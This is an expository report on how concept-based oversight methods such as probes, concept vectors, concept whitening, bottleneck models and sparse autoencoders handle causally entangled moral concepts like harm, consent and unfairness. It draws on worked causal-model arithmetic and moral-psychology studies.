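# Can a machine represent human concepts that are themselves causally entangled?

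## What it means for concepts such as harm and consent to be entangled

Concept-based oversight is the supervision of an AI model through properties that people can name and judge, such as "harmful", "unfair" or "the person agreed". These properties are called concepts, and the ones people use in moral judgement, such as harm, consent and fairness, are value concepts. A supervisor can read a concept's score from inside the model, set a threshold on it, overwrite it when it is wrong, or raise or lower it to change what the model does. Many methods treat each concept as a separate quantity that a supervisor can read or change without affecting the others, but the concepts may not be so separate in moral judgement.

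Suppose a manager gives one employee's Saturday shift to somebody else, and the employee loses a day's pay. An observer can ask whether the employee agreed to the change, whether it was harmful and whether it was unfair. If the employee had asked for the Saturday off, they would still lose the pay, but the observer would have much less reason to call the change harmful and less reason to call it unfair.

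Concepts are entangled when changing one changes another. Three separate yes-or-no dials can record the observer's verdicts on agreement, harm and unfairness, since together they can show all eight combinations. But they don't capture how those verdicts depend on each other. If somebody turns only the "agreed" dial from yes to no, the other two will probably no longer match the observer's verdicts on harm and unfairness, which would have shifted too. This entanglement is a property of the concepts and would exist even if there were no machines.

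### Where a supervisor finds a concept in a model

A neural network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, as it processes an input. Many concepts seem to correspond to a direction in the space of these numbers, and the further the activations lie along that direction, the higher the concept's score. A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on labelled examples to read one concept from the activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that needs no labels. It rewrites the activations as a few active features from a large stock, and people then have to work out what each feature represents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), places a successful probe near the bottom of its scale of evidence. Such a probe shows that information about the concept is present, but stronger claims require changing the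 feature and measuring the effect on the model's behaviour.

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of concepts chosen by people, then makes its decision from those predictions alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues trained one to predict ten clinical findings from a knee x-ray, including bone spurs, and to grade the severity of arthritis from those findings. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can overwrite that value and the model recalculates the grade. Researchers call this a concept intervention, but "concept correction" is a safer name because "intervention" has a different meaning in the study of causes.

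### The three judgements in numbers

A structural causal model is a set of equations that describe how each variable depends on its direct causes and chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The flame equals the gas level times the igniter (1 if pressed, 0 if not), and how well the meat cooks equals the flame times the meat variable (1 if there is meat on the grill, 0 if not). The equations run only from cause to effect, so more gas gives a bigger flame, but taking the meat off doesn't change the gas level.

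We can model the shift case with the same form. Let C = 1 when the person agreed, H = 1 when the observer judges the action harmful, and U = 1 when the observer judges it unfair. The numbers below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

- C is 1 with probability 0.5.
- H is 1 with probability 0.2 if C = 1, and with probability 0.8 if C = 0.
- U is 1 with probability 0.3 if C = 1, and with probability 0.7 if C = 0.

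H and U depend on C and on their own separate chance, and on nothing else. Out of 100 cases, the model gives on average:

| | Harmful and unfair | Harmful only | Unfair only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed (C = 1) | 3 | 7 | 12 | 28 |
| Did not agree (C = 0) | 28 | 12 | 7 | 3 |

For two yes-or-no variables A and B, the correlation is P(A=1, B=1) − P(A=1)P(B=1), divided by the product of the two standard deviations. Here each variable is 1 in half the cases, so each standard deviation is 0.5 and their product is 0.25. In 10 of the 100 cases, C and H are both 1, so their correlation is (0.10 − 0.25) / 0.25 = −0.6. In 15 cases, C and U are both 1, so their correlation is −0.4. In 31 cases, H and U are both 1, so their correlation is (0.31 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 0.24.

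Neither judgement in that last correlation affects the other. The correlation comes entirely through C and equals −0.6 times −0.4. In the table, 28 of the 40 harmful cases without agreement are unfair, as are 7 of the 10 harmless cases without agreement, so the rate is 70% in both groups. Once somebody knows that the person did not agree, learning whether the case was harmful doesn't help them guess whether it was unfair. Philosophers say that C "screens off" H from U.

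Suppose a supervisor learns only that the observer judged a case harmful (H = 1). Of the 50 cases judged harmful, 40 lacked agreement, so the probability that the person did not agree rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The probability of an unfairness verdict rises from 0.5 to 0.62.

Forcing the harm verdict is different from observing it. An intervention, written do(H=1), replaces the equation for H with H = 1 and leaves the other equations alone. C is still equally likely to be 1 or 0, so P(C=0 | do(H=1)) and the probability of an unfairness verdict both stay at 0.5. In the grill example, a flame is normally evidence that there is gas, but if somebody has poured in kerosene and lit it with a match, the flame is no evidence either way. The counterpart for H would be something that settles the harm verdict independently of agreement, perhaps the news that the employee needed that day's pay for the rent.

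Forcing C, by contrast, changes both verdicts. The probability of the harm verdict is 0.8 under do(C=0) and 0.2 under do(C=1), and that of the unfairness verdict is 0.7 and 0.3. So agreement is entangled with harm and with unfairness, while harm and unfairness are only correlated with each other. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) defines a set of variables as disentangled if forcing some of them to any values leaves the distribution of each of the others unchanged, given their common causes. For H and U, this means that P(U | C, do(H=h)) = P(U | C), and likewise with H and U exchanged. Both equations hold, so H and U are disentangled despite their correlation of 0.24. If C is added to the set, the condition fails. When a method is described as producing "independent" concepts, the word may mean that they are uncorrelated or that they can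 change separately, and H and U are independent only in the second sense.

### Common cause, influence and definition

Moral judgements can go together because they share a cause or because one influences another. For example, deciding that the employee suffered may lead an observer to doubt that she really agreed, since she may have felt she could not refuse. In this case, C stands for whether the observer believes the employee agreed, and an arrow runs from H to C.

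This story can produce exactly the same table. Suppose H is 1 in half of all cases, the probability that the observer accepts that the person agreed is 0.2 when H = 1 and 0.8 when H = 0, and U depends on C as before. Every cell and correlation is the same. But do(H=1) now raises the probability of C = 0 to 0.8, whereas in the common-cause model it stays at 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal models states that a chain through the middle variable, in either direction, and a fork from it all imply the same pattern of dependence and independence. Without further assumptions or a known order in time, we could not distinguish these structures using any amount of passive data on the three judgements.

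Experiments can show whether one judgement influences another or both only share a cause. *Perturbation graphs, invariant causal prediction and causal relations in psychology* (2021) describes the procedure for three psychological variables where, unknown to the researcher, the first causes the second and the second causes the third. Changing the first affects the other two, changing the second affects only the third, and changing the third affects neither of the others. A further step tests whether the first affects the third directly or only through the second. In the shift case, a researcher would rewrite the story to change the agreement, then rewrite it to change the harm, and collect fresh verdicts each time. If changing the harm also changes the verdict on agreement, one judgement is influencing the other; if it doesn't, the common-cause model remains viable. Changing one thing at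 a time is hard, though. The line about the rent makes the loss worse, but it also suggests that the employee would never have volunteered, so an observer who reads it may revise both verdicts. Whether people's judgements do influence one another this way is an empirical question.

Concepts can also depend on each other by definition. "Theft" means, roughly, taking what belongs to someone without that person's consent, so changing the consent from no to yes always removes the theft. The missing consent is part of what makes the taking a theft, and no process leads from one to the other. The dependence is therefore not causal, even though it looks like an exceptionally strong causal effect by the standard of the last few paragraphs.

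Philosophers exclude such cases by requiring that a cause and its effect be distinct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), distinct events are not identical, neither is part of the other, and neither implies the other. Somebody who had not written "rr" would not have written "Larry", yet writing the two letters did not cause the writing of the name. Theft implies a lack of consent, so theft and lack of consent also fail the requirement. McDonald's *Causal Models and Metaphysics* reviews what this requirement means for the variables of a causal model. Several philosophers have proposed a related condition, that every combination of the variables' values should be possible.

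A practical way to test that condition is to try to describe a case for each combination. An action that was harmful although the person agreed is easy to imagine, and the table has ten of them. A theft to which the owner consented is a contradiction, so that cell of a table would stay empty however many cases anyone collected. The test depends on whether the description makes sense, because an empty cell is only a hint and the combination might just be rare.

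Definitional links also make interventions ambiguous. One could set "theft" to no by stopping the taking or by obtaining consent, and the two have different consequences. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* discusses the same problem in medicine, where total cholesterol combines HDL, which protects against heart disease, with LDL, which promotes it. A given total can come from low HDL and high LDL or from medium levels of both, and these may affect the heart quite differently, so "set total cholesterol to this level" is ambiguous.

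Two concepts may share an ingredient without either containing the other. The encyclopedia's entry on causal models gives an example with three unrelated quantities, X, Y and Z. The sums X + Y and Y + Z are correlated (at 0.5, if all three vary equally) but not causally related. "Theft" and "trespass" are plausibly like this, since both contain a lack of consent. The data alone would not distinguish the shared ingredient from a common cause, so one would have to examine what the words mean.

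It is also not always clear whether two concepts are distinct. McDonald gives the example of a railway with two tracks. If there can be only one train, "the left track is occupied" and "the right track is occupied" exclude each other and are not distinct, but if there can be a second train, they are. Whether concepts are distinct therefore depends on what we allow to vary, and harm may raise the same difficulty. If an observer counts any overriding of a person's wishes as a harm in itself, non-consent is part of what they mean by "harmful", but it is not if they mean lost pay or injury. The running example assumes the second meaning. A supervisor with real labels would have to find out which meaning the people who supplied them had in mind.

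### Entangled concepts and mixed representations

A mixed representation is a machine variable that carries information about several concepts at once. The mixing is a property of the machine, and it can occur even when the concepts are barely entangled. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* describes a neuron in an image model that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, although changing a cat does nothing to a car.

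One proposed reason for mixed representations is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Some of the feature directions must then overlap, so a reading along one picks up part of another. Neurons can also be mixed when the directions don't overlap because, as Shi and colleagues point out, two features can lie at right angles to each other and still each be spread over the same neurons. Whether a representation counts as mixed therefore depends on which machine variable the supervisor reads, such as a neuron or a direction.

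Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, found that language models mix two kinds of value, moral and grammatical, that people keep apart. (In their title, "entanglement" means what this report calls a mixed representation.) They wrote 17 sentences about actions that ranged from very immoral to very moral, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. People rated the 68 sentences for morality or grammar, and each average came from 41 ratings. The average morality and grammar ratings correlated at 0.05. Because the researchers varied the grammar while keeping the action the same, this is better evidence than an ordinary correlation that bad grammar did not make an action seem worse to people.

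The moral and grammar ratings from Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, correlated at 0.46. Its moral ratings were close to the human ones, but its grammar ratings were distorted. It rated a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop −3.77 for grammar on a scale from −10 to 10. Inside the model, scores along the moral and grammatical directions correlated at up to 0.75. Cho and colleagues found this effect for morality and grammar largely in open models, and did not find it in the closed models they tested.

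Conversely, a machine can, at least in principle, represent entangled concepts without mixing them. Marconato and colleagues describe a piece of metal whose temperature affects its colour. A machine stores the temperature in two variables, one in Celsius and one in Fahrenheit, and the colour in a third. Heating the metal changes all three variables, but changing its colour by some other means changes only the third. Each variable represents a single concept, and the temperature and colour variables change together when the metal is heated because its temperature affects its colour.

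In the running example, suppose that a machine has one score that depends only on agreement, C, and another that depends only on harm, H, each rising with its concept. The scores correlate at −0.6, as the concepts do, even though neither score mixes the two. If the harm score were instead H + 0.5 × (1 − C), it would be half a point higher whenever the person did not agree. Changing the agreement while holding the harm verdict fixed would then move the score by half a point, when it should not move at all. This score's correlation with agreement is −0.81. A correlation between two scores therefore does not by itself show mixing, and in this example a correlation of zero would be an error.

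*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) compares people's ratings of 301 words on 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and soft–hard, with directions for the same scales in the vectors that language models assign to words. People tend to rate soft things as kind, and the models' directions overlapped in a similar pattern. A standard transformation that reduces such overlap lowered the average correlation between the models' scores and the human ratings by about 20%. Some of the overlap was evidently information about how people use the words, and reducing the overlap removed part of that information. The ratings don't show why softness and kindness go together, and the link may be causal, definitional or neither.

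## Checking which kind of independence a method assumes

Methods in interpretability and concept-based oversight do not all assume that concepts are independent. A few force the machine's representations of different concepts to be uncorrelated. Most read or predict each concept separately, which often works even when the concepts are correlated, but problems arise when somebody changes one concept and leaves the rest alone. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) object that researchers usually evaluate features one at a time and "under implicit independence assumptions that may not hold in practice". A supervisor checking a method has to know which kind of independence it needs, because researchers use the word for at least three different things.

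### Uncorrelated, independent given the input, separately changeable

Concepts are uncorrelated if, across a collection of cases, knowing one doesn't help you guess another. Agreement and harm in the shift example have a correlation of −0.6, so they don't meet this condition.

Concepts are independent given the input if, once the input is known, learning the value of one concept gives no further information about the others. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, write this as p(c | x) = p(c₁ | x) × … × p(cₖ | x), where x is the input and c₁ to cₖ are the concepts.

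This claim is about one case at a time. If the machine reads written descriptions detailed enough to settle all three verdicts, every probability is 0 or 1 and the equation holds automatically, even though agreement and harm are still correlated across cases. The equation also holds if a description reveals only the agreement, because C screens off H from U. But if the descriptions reveal nothing about any of the three, each verdict has a probability of 0.5, and multiplying gives each of the eight combinations 12.5 cases in 100. The true numbers range from 3 to 28. Van Krieken and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with part of its view blocked.

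Concepts are separately changeable if setting some of them by intervention leaves the others unchanged. Marconato and colleagues call such concepts disentangled.

A method can need one of these kinds of independence without the others. Harm and unfairness are separately changeable but correlated. With fully detailed descriptions, all three concepts are independent given the input, yet changing the agreement still changes the other two. Concepts can also be uncorrelated without being separately changeable. Suppose a harm verdict made the observer 24 percentage points less likely to call the action unfair at any given level of agreement, while a lack of agreement still made an unfairness verdict 40 points more likely. The two effects would cancel, leaving no correlation between harm and unfairness, but forcing the harm verdict would still affect the unfairness verdict.

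### Probes and concept activation vectors

When researchers train probes separately, each probe's loss (the error that training reduces) uses the labels for only one concept. This procedure does not require the concepts to be uncorrelated, and a correlation can be useful to someone who only wants a good guess about harm. But it also makes it hard to know what the probe detects. In the shift data, a "harm" probe that actually detects the lack of agreement is right in 80 of 100 cases. It is wrong in the other 20, where there is harm despite agreement or no harm despite a lack of agreement. A supervisor needs enough cases of that kind before treating the score as a score for harm. Mueller and colleagues note that if two concepts always occur together, no method can separate them without further assumptions, but that a couple of exceptions are enough in theory.

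They also tested their own probes by requiring each to predict its own concept accurately and every other concept no better than chance. This evaluation assumes that the concepts are uncorrelated. It is sensible for their concepts, which included the tense and sentiment of artificially generated sentences, but it would be wrong for the shift data, where a perfect harm score would also predict agreement 80% of the time.

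A probe that predicts a concept accurately may still be a poor tool for changing it. Koh and colleagues point out that finding a combination of neurons that predicts a concept doesn't show how to modify the activations so that only that concept changes.

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) use a probe to find a concept activation vector, a direction along which a model's activations can be shifted. They collect examples of a concept, sometimes as few as 30 images, and train a linear classifier to tell them from random examples. The vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. To test whether stripes matter when a model recognizes zebras, they calculate the effect of nudging the activations along the "striped" vector and report the share of zebra pictures for which the nudge raises the zebra score.

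Kim and colleagues did not expect vectors for related concepts to be at right angles. They call the overlap between, for example, brown hair and black hair natural, and suggest training another vector that contrasts the two. Concepts therefore don't have to be uncorrelated for each to have a vector. But treating the resulting score as a measure of one concept alone does require uncorrelated concepts, or at least evidence that the vector does not also reflect a second concept.

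Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, showed how this goes wrong with pictures of coloured shapes. In one version of the data, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In another, only triangles could be red. They trained a model on each version and tested which concepts mattered to the class "striped triangles", which doesn't depend on colour. In the first model only stripes and triangle scored highly, but in the second red did too. The second model had classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, so Nicolson and colleagues thought it unlikely that it used red at all. It could still have given red a little weight without making mistakes, but the overlap between the vectors for red and triangle is enough to explain the score. Nicolson and colleagues recommend comparing the vectors for related concepts and checking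 that the expected dependencies appear. By this standard, vectors for agreement and harm that showed no relation would be suspicious.

### Forcing concepts apart

Some researchers remove the overlap instead. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, worked with photographs of celebrities, in which beards and neckties both occur mostly on men. Vectors trained separately for such concepts point in similar directions, and adding "necktie" to a face can also add a moustache. Their remedy is to train the vectors together with the loss

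L = L_vectors + α‖VVᵀ − I‖²,

where each row of V is one concept's vector and I is the identity matrix. The last term is zero when the vectors have length 1 and are all at right angles, and α sets how much this counts. If α is very large, the likely result is a set of perpendicular directions that have nothing to do with the concepts. With moderate settings, Erogullari and colleagues made the vectors almost perfectly perpendicular and lost little of their ability to tell examples of a concept from other images.

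Making concept vectors perpendicular builds in the assumption that the concepts are "separately changeable". Adding t times the vector v to the activations changes the reading along another vector w by t(v·w), which is zero when v and w are perpendicular. This is right for neckties and beards, because a man can put on a tie without growing a beard, and the harm verdict can likewise change without the unfairness verdict. It is wrong for agreement and harm, because lowering the agreement would leave the harm reading at that layer unchanged when it should change. Erogullari and colleagues also allow a different penalty for each pair of concepts, so a supervisor who knew which concepts were entangled could relax the penalty for those pairs.

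Concept whitening goes further and requires uncorrelated activations. In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) replace one layer of an image network with a module that subtracts the average activation and multiplies the result by a matrix W, chosen so that WᵀW = Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This gives every axis a variance of 1 and removes the correlations between axes. The module then rotates the axes, which keeps them uncorrelated, so that examples of each chosen concept have high activations on that concept's axis.

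The assumption is part of the architecture here, so no amount of training data can override it. Suppose the agreement axis matches agreement perfectly. Because the harm axis must be uncorrelated with it, its correlation with harm can be at most √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8. The best such axis measures the harm verdict minus whatever the agreement already predicts:

| | Agreed | Did not agree |
|---|---|---|
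| Harmful | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Harmless | −0.5 | −2.0 |

A supervisor who flagged every score above 1 would catch the 10 harmful cases in which the person agreed and miss the 40 in which the person did not. A threshold at zero would still separate harmful cases from harmless ones. But the score now measures how surprising the harm verdict is, given the agreement, and a supervisor would not guess this from the name of the axis.

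Whitening still works well on many images. Chen and colleagues found that it changed scene-recognition accuracy by less than one percentage point. Examples of two different concepts were on average 94% as similar as examples of the same concept in an ordinary network, and 35% as similar after whitening. An image can also score high on two uncorrelated axes at once, as a picture of a person in bed did. But Chen and colleagues concede that complete decorrelation may be too strong a requirement for concepts such as "airplane" and "sky". They suggest grouping correlated concepts and requiring independence only between groups. Agreement, harm and unfairness would presumably all fall into one group.

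### One output per concept

The original concept bottleneck model has one output per concept, and its loss sums the error on each. For yes-or-no concepts with cross-entropy error, that sum is −log[p(c₁ | x) × … × p(cₖ | x)]. Training a bottleneck this way therefore fits a model in which the concepts are independent given the input.

This assumption is much weaker than treating the concepts as uncorrelated. All the outputs use one shared network that receives the whole input. If the descriptions determine the three verdicts, three accurate outputs will reproduce the entire table of 100 cases, including the correlation of −0.6, even though no output receives the value of another.

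Multiplying separate outputs can give the wrong joint probability when the input doesn't settle the verdicts. If a description reveals nothing about the three verdicts, the probability that an action was both harmful and not agreed to is 0.4, but multiplying separate outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 gives 0.25. A rule that stops such actions when the probability exceeds 0.3 would let this one through if it used the product.

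Concepts that exclude each other by definition make the difficulty worse. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) studies systems in which a neural network predicts concepts and a set of logical rules is applied to those predictions. Its example is a traffic light that cannot be red and green at once. A network with separate outputs cannot express "red or green, equally likely, but never both", because giving each colour a probability of 0.5 gives both together a probability of 0.25. The network can satisfy the rule only by setting one of the two probabilities to zero, so training on the rule pushes it towards ruling out one colour without evidence. The same would happen with "theft" and "the owner consented".

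Researchers disagree about how widely this result applies. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, call independence "a modelling choice" and say that the negative results apply only to models that impose it. Some systems represent the concepts jointly. Others, such as the programming language DeepProbLog, use rules to derive dependent concepts from independent random events, much as the equations in the running example do. In their 2025 paper, van Krieken and colleagues accept that such languages can represent any distribution, but only if somebody adds the extra variables to the program. They say that people testing these systems on shared benchmarks don't add them in practice. Both sides can be right, so a supervisor needs to check whether the particular model assumes its concepts are independent.

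Correcting a concept exposes the assumption even when the input was clear. Suppose a bottleneck misclassifies the employee's refusal as consent and outputs 1 for agreement, 0.2 for harm and 0.3 for unfairness. The supervisor changes agreement to 0. The model then recalculates its decision from 0, 0.2 and 0.3, although the probabilities of harm and unfairness without agreement are 0.8 and 0.7. Those two outputs came from the same error, but the model has no mechanism for updating them when agreement is corrected.

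A correction also differs from a what-if question because it supplies a fact that was true of the case all along, so the model should treat it as an observation. If the agreement is unknown and the supervisor corrects the harm verdict to 1, the probability that the person did not agree should rise from 0.5 to 0.8, even though harm has no effect on agreement in this example. The original bottleneck gets this wrong because it treats the concepts as independent given the input. A question like "What if the employee had refused?" is about a forced change, so leaving the other outputs alone is right only if the concepts are separately changeable.

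Koh and colleagues state that they study changes to the model's predicted values, not to the concepts in reality. They also handled one kind of dependence by hand. Their bird model has 112 yes-or-no attributes, including separate ones for a red wing and a black wing. They correct such attributes as a group, because a person who names the wing's colour settles all of them.

### Methods that look for the concepts themselves

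A sparse autoencoder has no concept labels, so its loss, which rewards accurate reconstruction from few active features, cannot require named concepts to be independent. Mueller and colleagues explain that the common designs do make assumptions about geometry. One type assumes that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the rest, and another assumes that concepts differ in their angle. People assume independence later, when they name the features one by one and steer with a single feature, expecting only the named concept to change. This works only if the concepts can change separately and the model handles them separately. Mueller and colleagues found that steering one feature often changed several concepts, even when most features tracked only one.

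Disentangled representation learning trains a model so that each of its variables encodes at most one of the underlying factors that produced the data. Marconato and colleagues describe a test that fixes one factor, forces the others to new values and measures how much the model's variable changes. The definition of disentanglement assumes that each factor can be changed separately, though the factors may still be correlated. Some training methods make a stronger assumption. According to Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, two variants of the bottleneck, GlanceNets and CoLiDR, begin by splitting images into factors with independent probability distributions. Such a model would start from a false assumption about agreement and harm, which are not independent. Even the test fails for theft and consent, since nobody can hold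 the theft fixed and force the owner's consent to yes.

### The complaint about strict independence

Sinha and Zhang list "strict concept independence" among the five main limitations of models trained on labelled concepts. They write that bottlenecks assume concepts to be "mutually independent of each other", but don't say in which sense. They think this assumption may be valid for concepts that can be seen directly, such as colour, but is harder to justify for more semantic ones. They also say it leads to leakage, where a concept's machine value carries information beyond what the concept means.

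If "independent" means uncorrelated, the complaint is wrong about the original bottleneck, whose outputs can reproduce any correlation that the input reveals. Colour is also an odd example of a safe case, since a wholly red wing cannot be black. If "independent" means independent given the input, the complaint is right about the outputs and the loss, but the assumption does little harm while the input is clear and nobody intervenes. The complaint is strongest when someone corrects a concept, because the original bottleneck leaves the other concepts unchanged even when they should change.

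The link to leakage is weaker. Correlation cannot be the only cause, because the survey cites work by Mahinpei and colleagues in which training the concepts and the final task together caused leakage even after the researchers had decorrelated the concepts. Sinha and Zhang also say that nobody has yet systematically analysed the lack of structure between concepts. The remedies they list mostly add such structure, for example by arranging concepts in hierarchies or decision trees. A hierarchy suits "red wing" as a kind of "coloured wing", but it has no obvious place for agreement, which affects harm without being a kind of harm.

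| Method | Independence it relies on | Use at which it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained singly | Uncorrelated, or enough cases where the concepts come apart | Taking the score to mean one concept |
| Concept activation vector | None in training; uncorrelated when somebody interprets the score, separately changeable when they steer | Saying which concept a model is sensitive to; steering |
| Vectors forced to right angles | Separately changeable, through the loss | Steering a concept that affects others |
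| Concept whitening | Uncorrelated, through the architecture | Reading a score or setting a threshold on it |
| Original concept bottleneck | Independent given the input, through the outputs and the loss | Unclear inputs; correcting one concept |
| Sparse autoencoder | None between named concepts in training; separately changeable in use | Steering with a single feature |
| Disentangled representation learning | Separately changeable, by definition; uncorrelated in some versions | Training on entangled concepts; testing by forced changes |

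## Measuring how judgements of harm depend on other moral judgements

Several of the methods above leave a model's harm reading unchanged when another concept is changed. This would be a mistake if people's own harm judgements would have changed. Most of the relevant experiments pair harm with wrongness, the overall verdict that an act is morally wrong, so this section adds wrongness as a fourth judgement alongside agreement, harm and unfairness.

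### Changing one judgement at a time

To test whether judgements of wrongness influence judgements of harm, an experimenter needs two versions of a story that differ in how wrong the act seems but not in the damage it does. In the shift case, the manager could give the employee's Saturday shift to a colleague either because the colleague is short of money or to spite the employee. The employee loses one day's pay either way and never learns the reason. The experimenter randomly assigns each reader one version and asks how wrong the act was and how much it harmed the employee. If readers of the spite version report more harm, their judgement of wrongness has probably affected their judgement of harm.

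The opposite test changes the damage and keeps the manager's conduct fixed. In one version the lost pay makes the employee miss the rent, which the manager could not have foreseen, and in the other it doesn't. A difference in the wrongness ratings would suggest that judgements of harm affect judgements of wrongness.

Both tests need a detail that directly affects only one of the judgements. If a manager is described as spiteful, readers may expect the manager to do the same thing again and count that future harm, which is different from judging the original harm to be worse. Random assignment doesn't solve this, because it only makes the two groups of readers alike. The order of the questions also matters, since somebody who has just called an act very wrong may feel obliged to report some harm.

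Many studies instead use mediation analysis, a statistical method for checking whether one variable affects another through a third. The analyst measures how well the first variable predicts the second, then repeats the calculation with the third held constant. If the link weakens, the analyst concludes that the third variable carries part of the effect.

Mediation analysis of ratings alone can lead to a confident but wrong conclusion. In the shift table, unfairness verdicts are 24 points more common among harmful cases than among harmless ones, and the gap disappears when agreement is held constant. A researcher who treated harm as the starting cause would conclude that it affects unfairness entirely through agreement, although in that model harm affects neither agreement nor unfairness.

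Randomizing the first of three variables doesn't show which of the other two comes first. Suppose an experimenter randomly varies how disgusting a story is, and disgust raises judgements of wrongness, which in turn raise judgements of harm, with standardized effects of 0.6 and 0.8. Disgust and harm then correlate at 0.48. With harm held constant, the coefficient of disgust on wrongness falls from 0.6 to (0.6 − 0.48 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.48²), or about 0.28. More than half of the effect of disgust on wrongness therefore seems to run through harm, even though harm has no effect on wrongness in this example.

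### Acts that people condemn without naming a victim

In *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) asked whether people condemn acts they consider harmless. They interviewed 360 adults and children, richer and poorer, in Philadelphia and the Brazilian cities of Recife and Porto Alegre about stories of private acts with no obvious victim. In one story, a woman cuts up an old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the rags. In another, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it.

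The interviewers asked whether each act was wrong and why, whether it hurt anyone, and whether seeing it would bother the person. They also asked whether somebody should stop or punish the actor and whether the act would be wrong in a country where it was customary. Most adults named no victim of any kind in four of the five stories they heard (the exception involved incest). Adults named a victim other than the actor in only 13% of their responses.

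Many people condemned the acts anyway. Among adults in Philadelphia, 80% of the poorer group would stop or punish the family that ate its dog, compared with 10% of the university students. Haidt and colleagues then kept only the responses in which a person said an act was harmless but would bother them. The share who called the acts wrong everywhere, averaged over the groups of adults, barely changed, from 44% to 47%. In the filtered responses, the share was 76% among poorer adults in Recife and 10% among the Philadelphia students.

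This is good evidence that people can condemn an act without reporting harm. The same data are weaker evidence on whether harm or offence causes the condemnation. In the seven groups that mostly condemned the acts, answers about universal wrongness matched answers about being bothered 70% of the time and answers about harm 56% of the time. In the four permissive groups, the figures were 55% for being bothered and 66% for harm. Haidt and colleagues took this as a sign that the link between harm and judgement is strong in some cultures and weak in others.

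But match rates depend heavily on how often people say yes. Going by the group averages, people in the seven condemning groups called roughly three quarters of the acts universally wrong, would have been bothered by two thirds and named a victim in two fifths. At those rates, unrelated answers would match the judgements of universal wrongness about 59% of the time for bother and 45% for harm. The actual match rates are both about 11 points above chance, so the apparent advantage of offence over harm mostly disappears.

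Haidt and colleagues also did not manipulate harm or wrongness, so their study cannot show the direction of any causal link between them. They acknowledged this, and suspected that people sometimes condemn an act first and find the harm later. For example, one child, asked why it was wrong to clean with the flag, hesitantly suggested that the flag might clog the drain. Their proposed model already had arrows in both directions between harm and moral judgement.

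### The case for harm in every moral judgement

The psychologist Kurt Gray and his colleagues give harm a much larger role. On their theory, dyadic morality, people judge an act to be more immoral the more closely it matches a mental template in which somebody intentionally damages a vulnerable victim. Once people consider an act immoral, they also tend to fill in whatever the template still lacks, such as a victim, so judgements of harm and immorality can strengthen each other.

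Gray's group used made-up verbs to test whether perceiving harm makes people judge an act wrong. People read, under time pressure, that John "gished" Mary, and that she then cried or laughed. They condemned John more when Mary cried, and also when he had gished her intentionally. The invented verb removes existing opinions about the act, but it doesn't isolate harm completely, because a reader who learns that Mary cried may infer that gishing is something like hitting and condemn it for being that sort of act. Also, intention counts as harm only under the theory's own definition.

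In studies with seven-year-olds, researchers changed judgements of harm and judgements of wrongness in turn. When adults told the children that an arbitrary action, such as covering one's head with sticks, was harmful, the children judged it immoral and still did so three months later. When adults said only that such an action was wrong, the children came to associate it with harm. These studies are close to the pair of tests described for the shift case, and they support a causal link in each direction, at least for unfamiliar acts that children hear about from adults.

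Gray and colleagues also tested whether people perceive harm when they aren't asked to justify a moral judgement. After reading about supposedly harmless wrongs, such as desecrating a Bible, people saw more suffering in pictures of children but not more boredom. In another experiment, reading about flag burning made unrelated injuries seem more painful but didn't make Chinese characters seem more unpleasant. These comparisons make a general bad mood a less likely explanation. Still, ratings of unrelated children and injuries don't show whether people thought the wrongs themselves had hurt anyone.

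### Three objections

Pizarro and Tannenbaum, in *Mindless, Harmless, and Blameworthy*, praise the theory's simplicity but doubt that it can account for several documented features of moral judgement. Moral foundations theory treats harm as one moral concern among several. Its defenders, in a reply published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, accuse Gray's group of a "bait-and-switch" between weak and strong versions of the harm hypothesis. In the weak version, harm can be personal, collective, institutional or even spiritual.

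How broadly harm is defined affects whether its link to wrongness can be treated as causal. If damage to a flag or to somebody's purity counts as harm, almost every wrong has a victim, and the link becomes partly definitional, like the one between theft and lack of consent. Ditto, Liu and Wojcik (2012) objected to an earlier statement of the theory because it seemed to build interpersonal harm into the meaning of morality. If harm is defined narrowly, as pain, injury or lost money for example, it makes sense to ask whether one judgement causes the other, but the claim that all wrongs involve harm becomes much harder to defend. Harm in this narrow sense also isn't enough to make an act wrong, since people accept dentistry and deserved punishment.

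Gray's side replies that Haidt and colleagues asked the wrong question. People may perceive degrees of harm without being able to name who suffered, and slow, deliberate answers may hide those perceptions. This is possible, and a yes-or-no question about who was hurt would miss such perceptions. But this explanation makes the theory hard to test by asking people, which is how anyone would normally collect harm labels.

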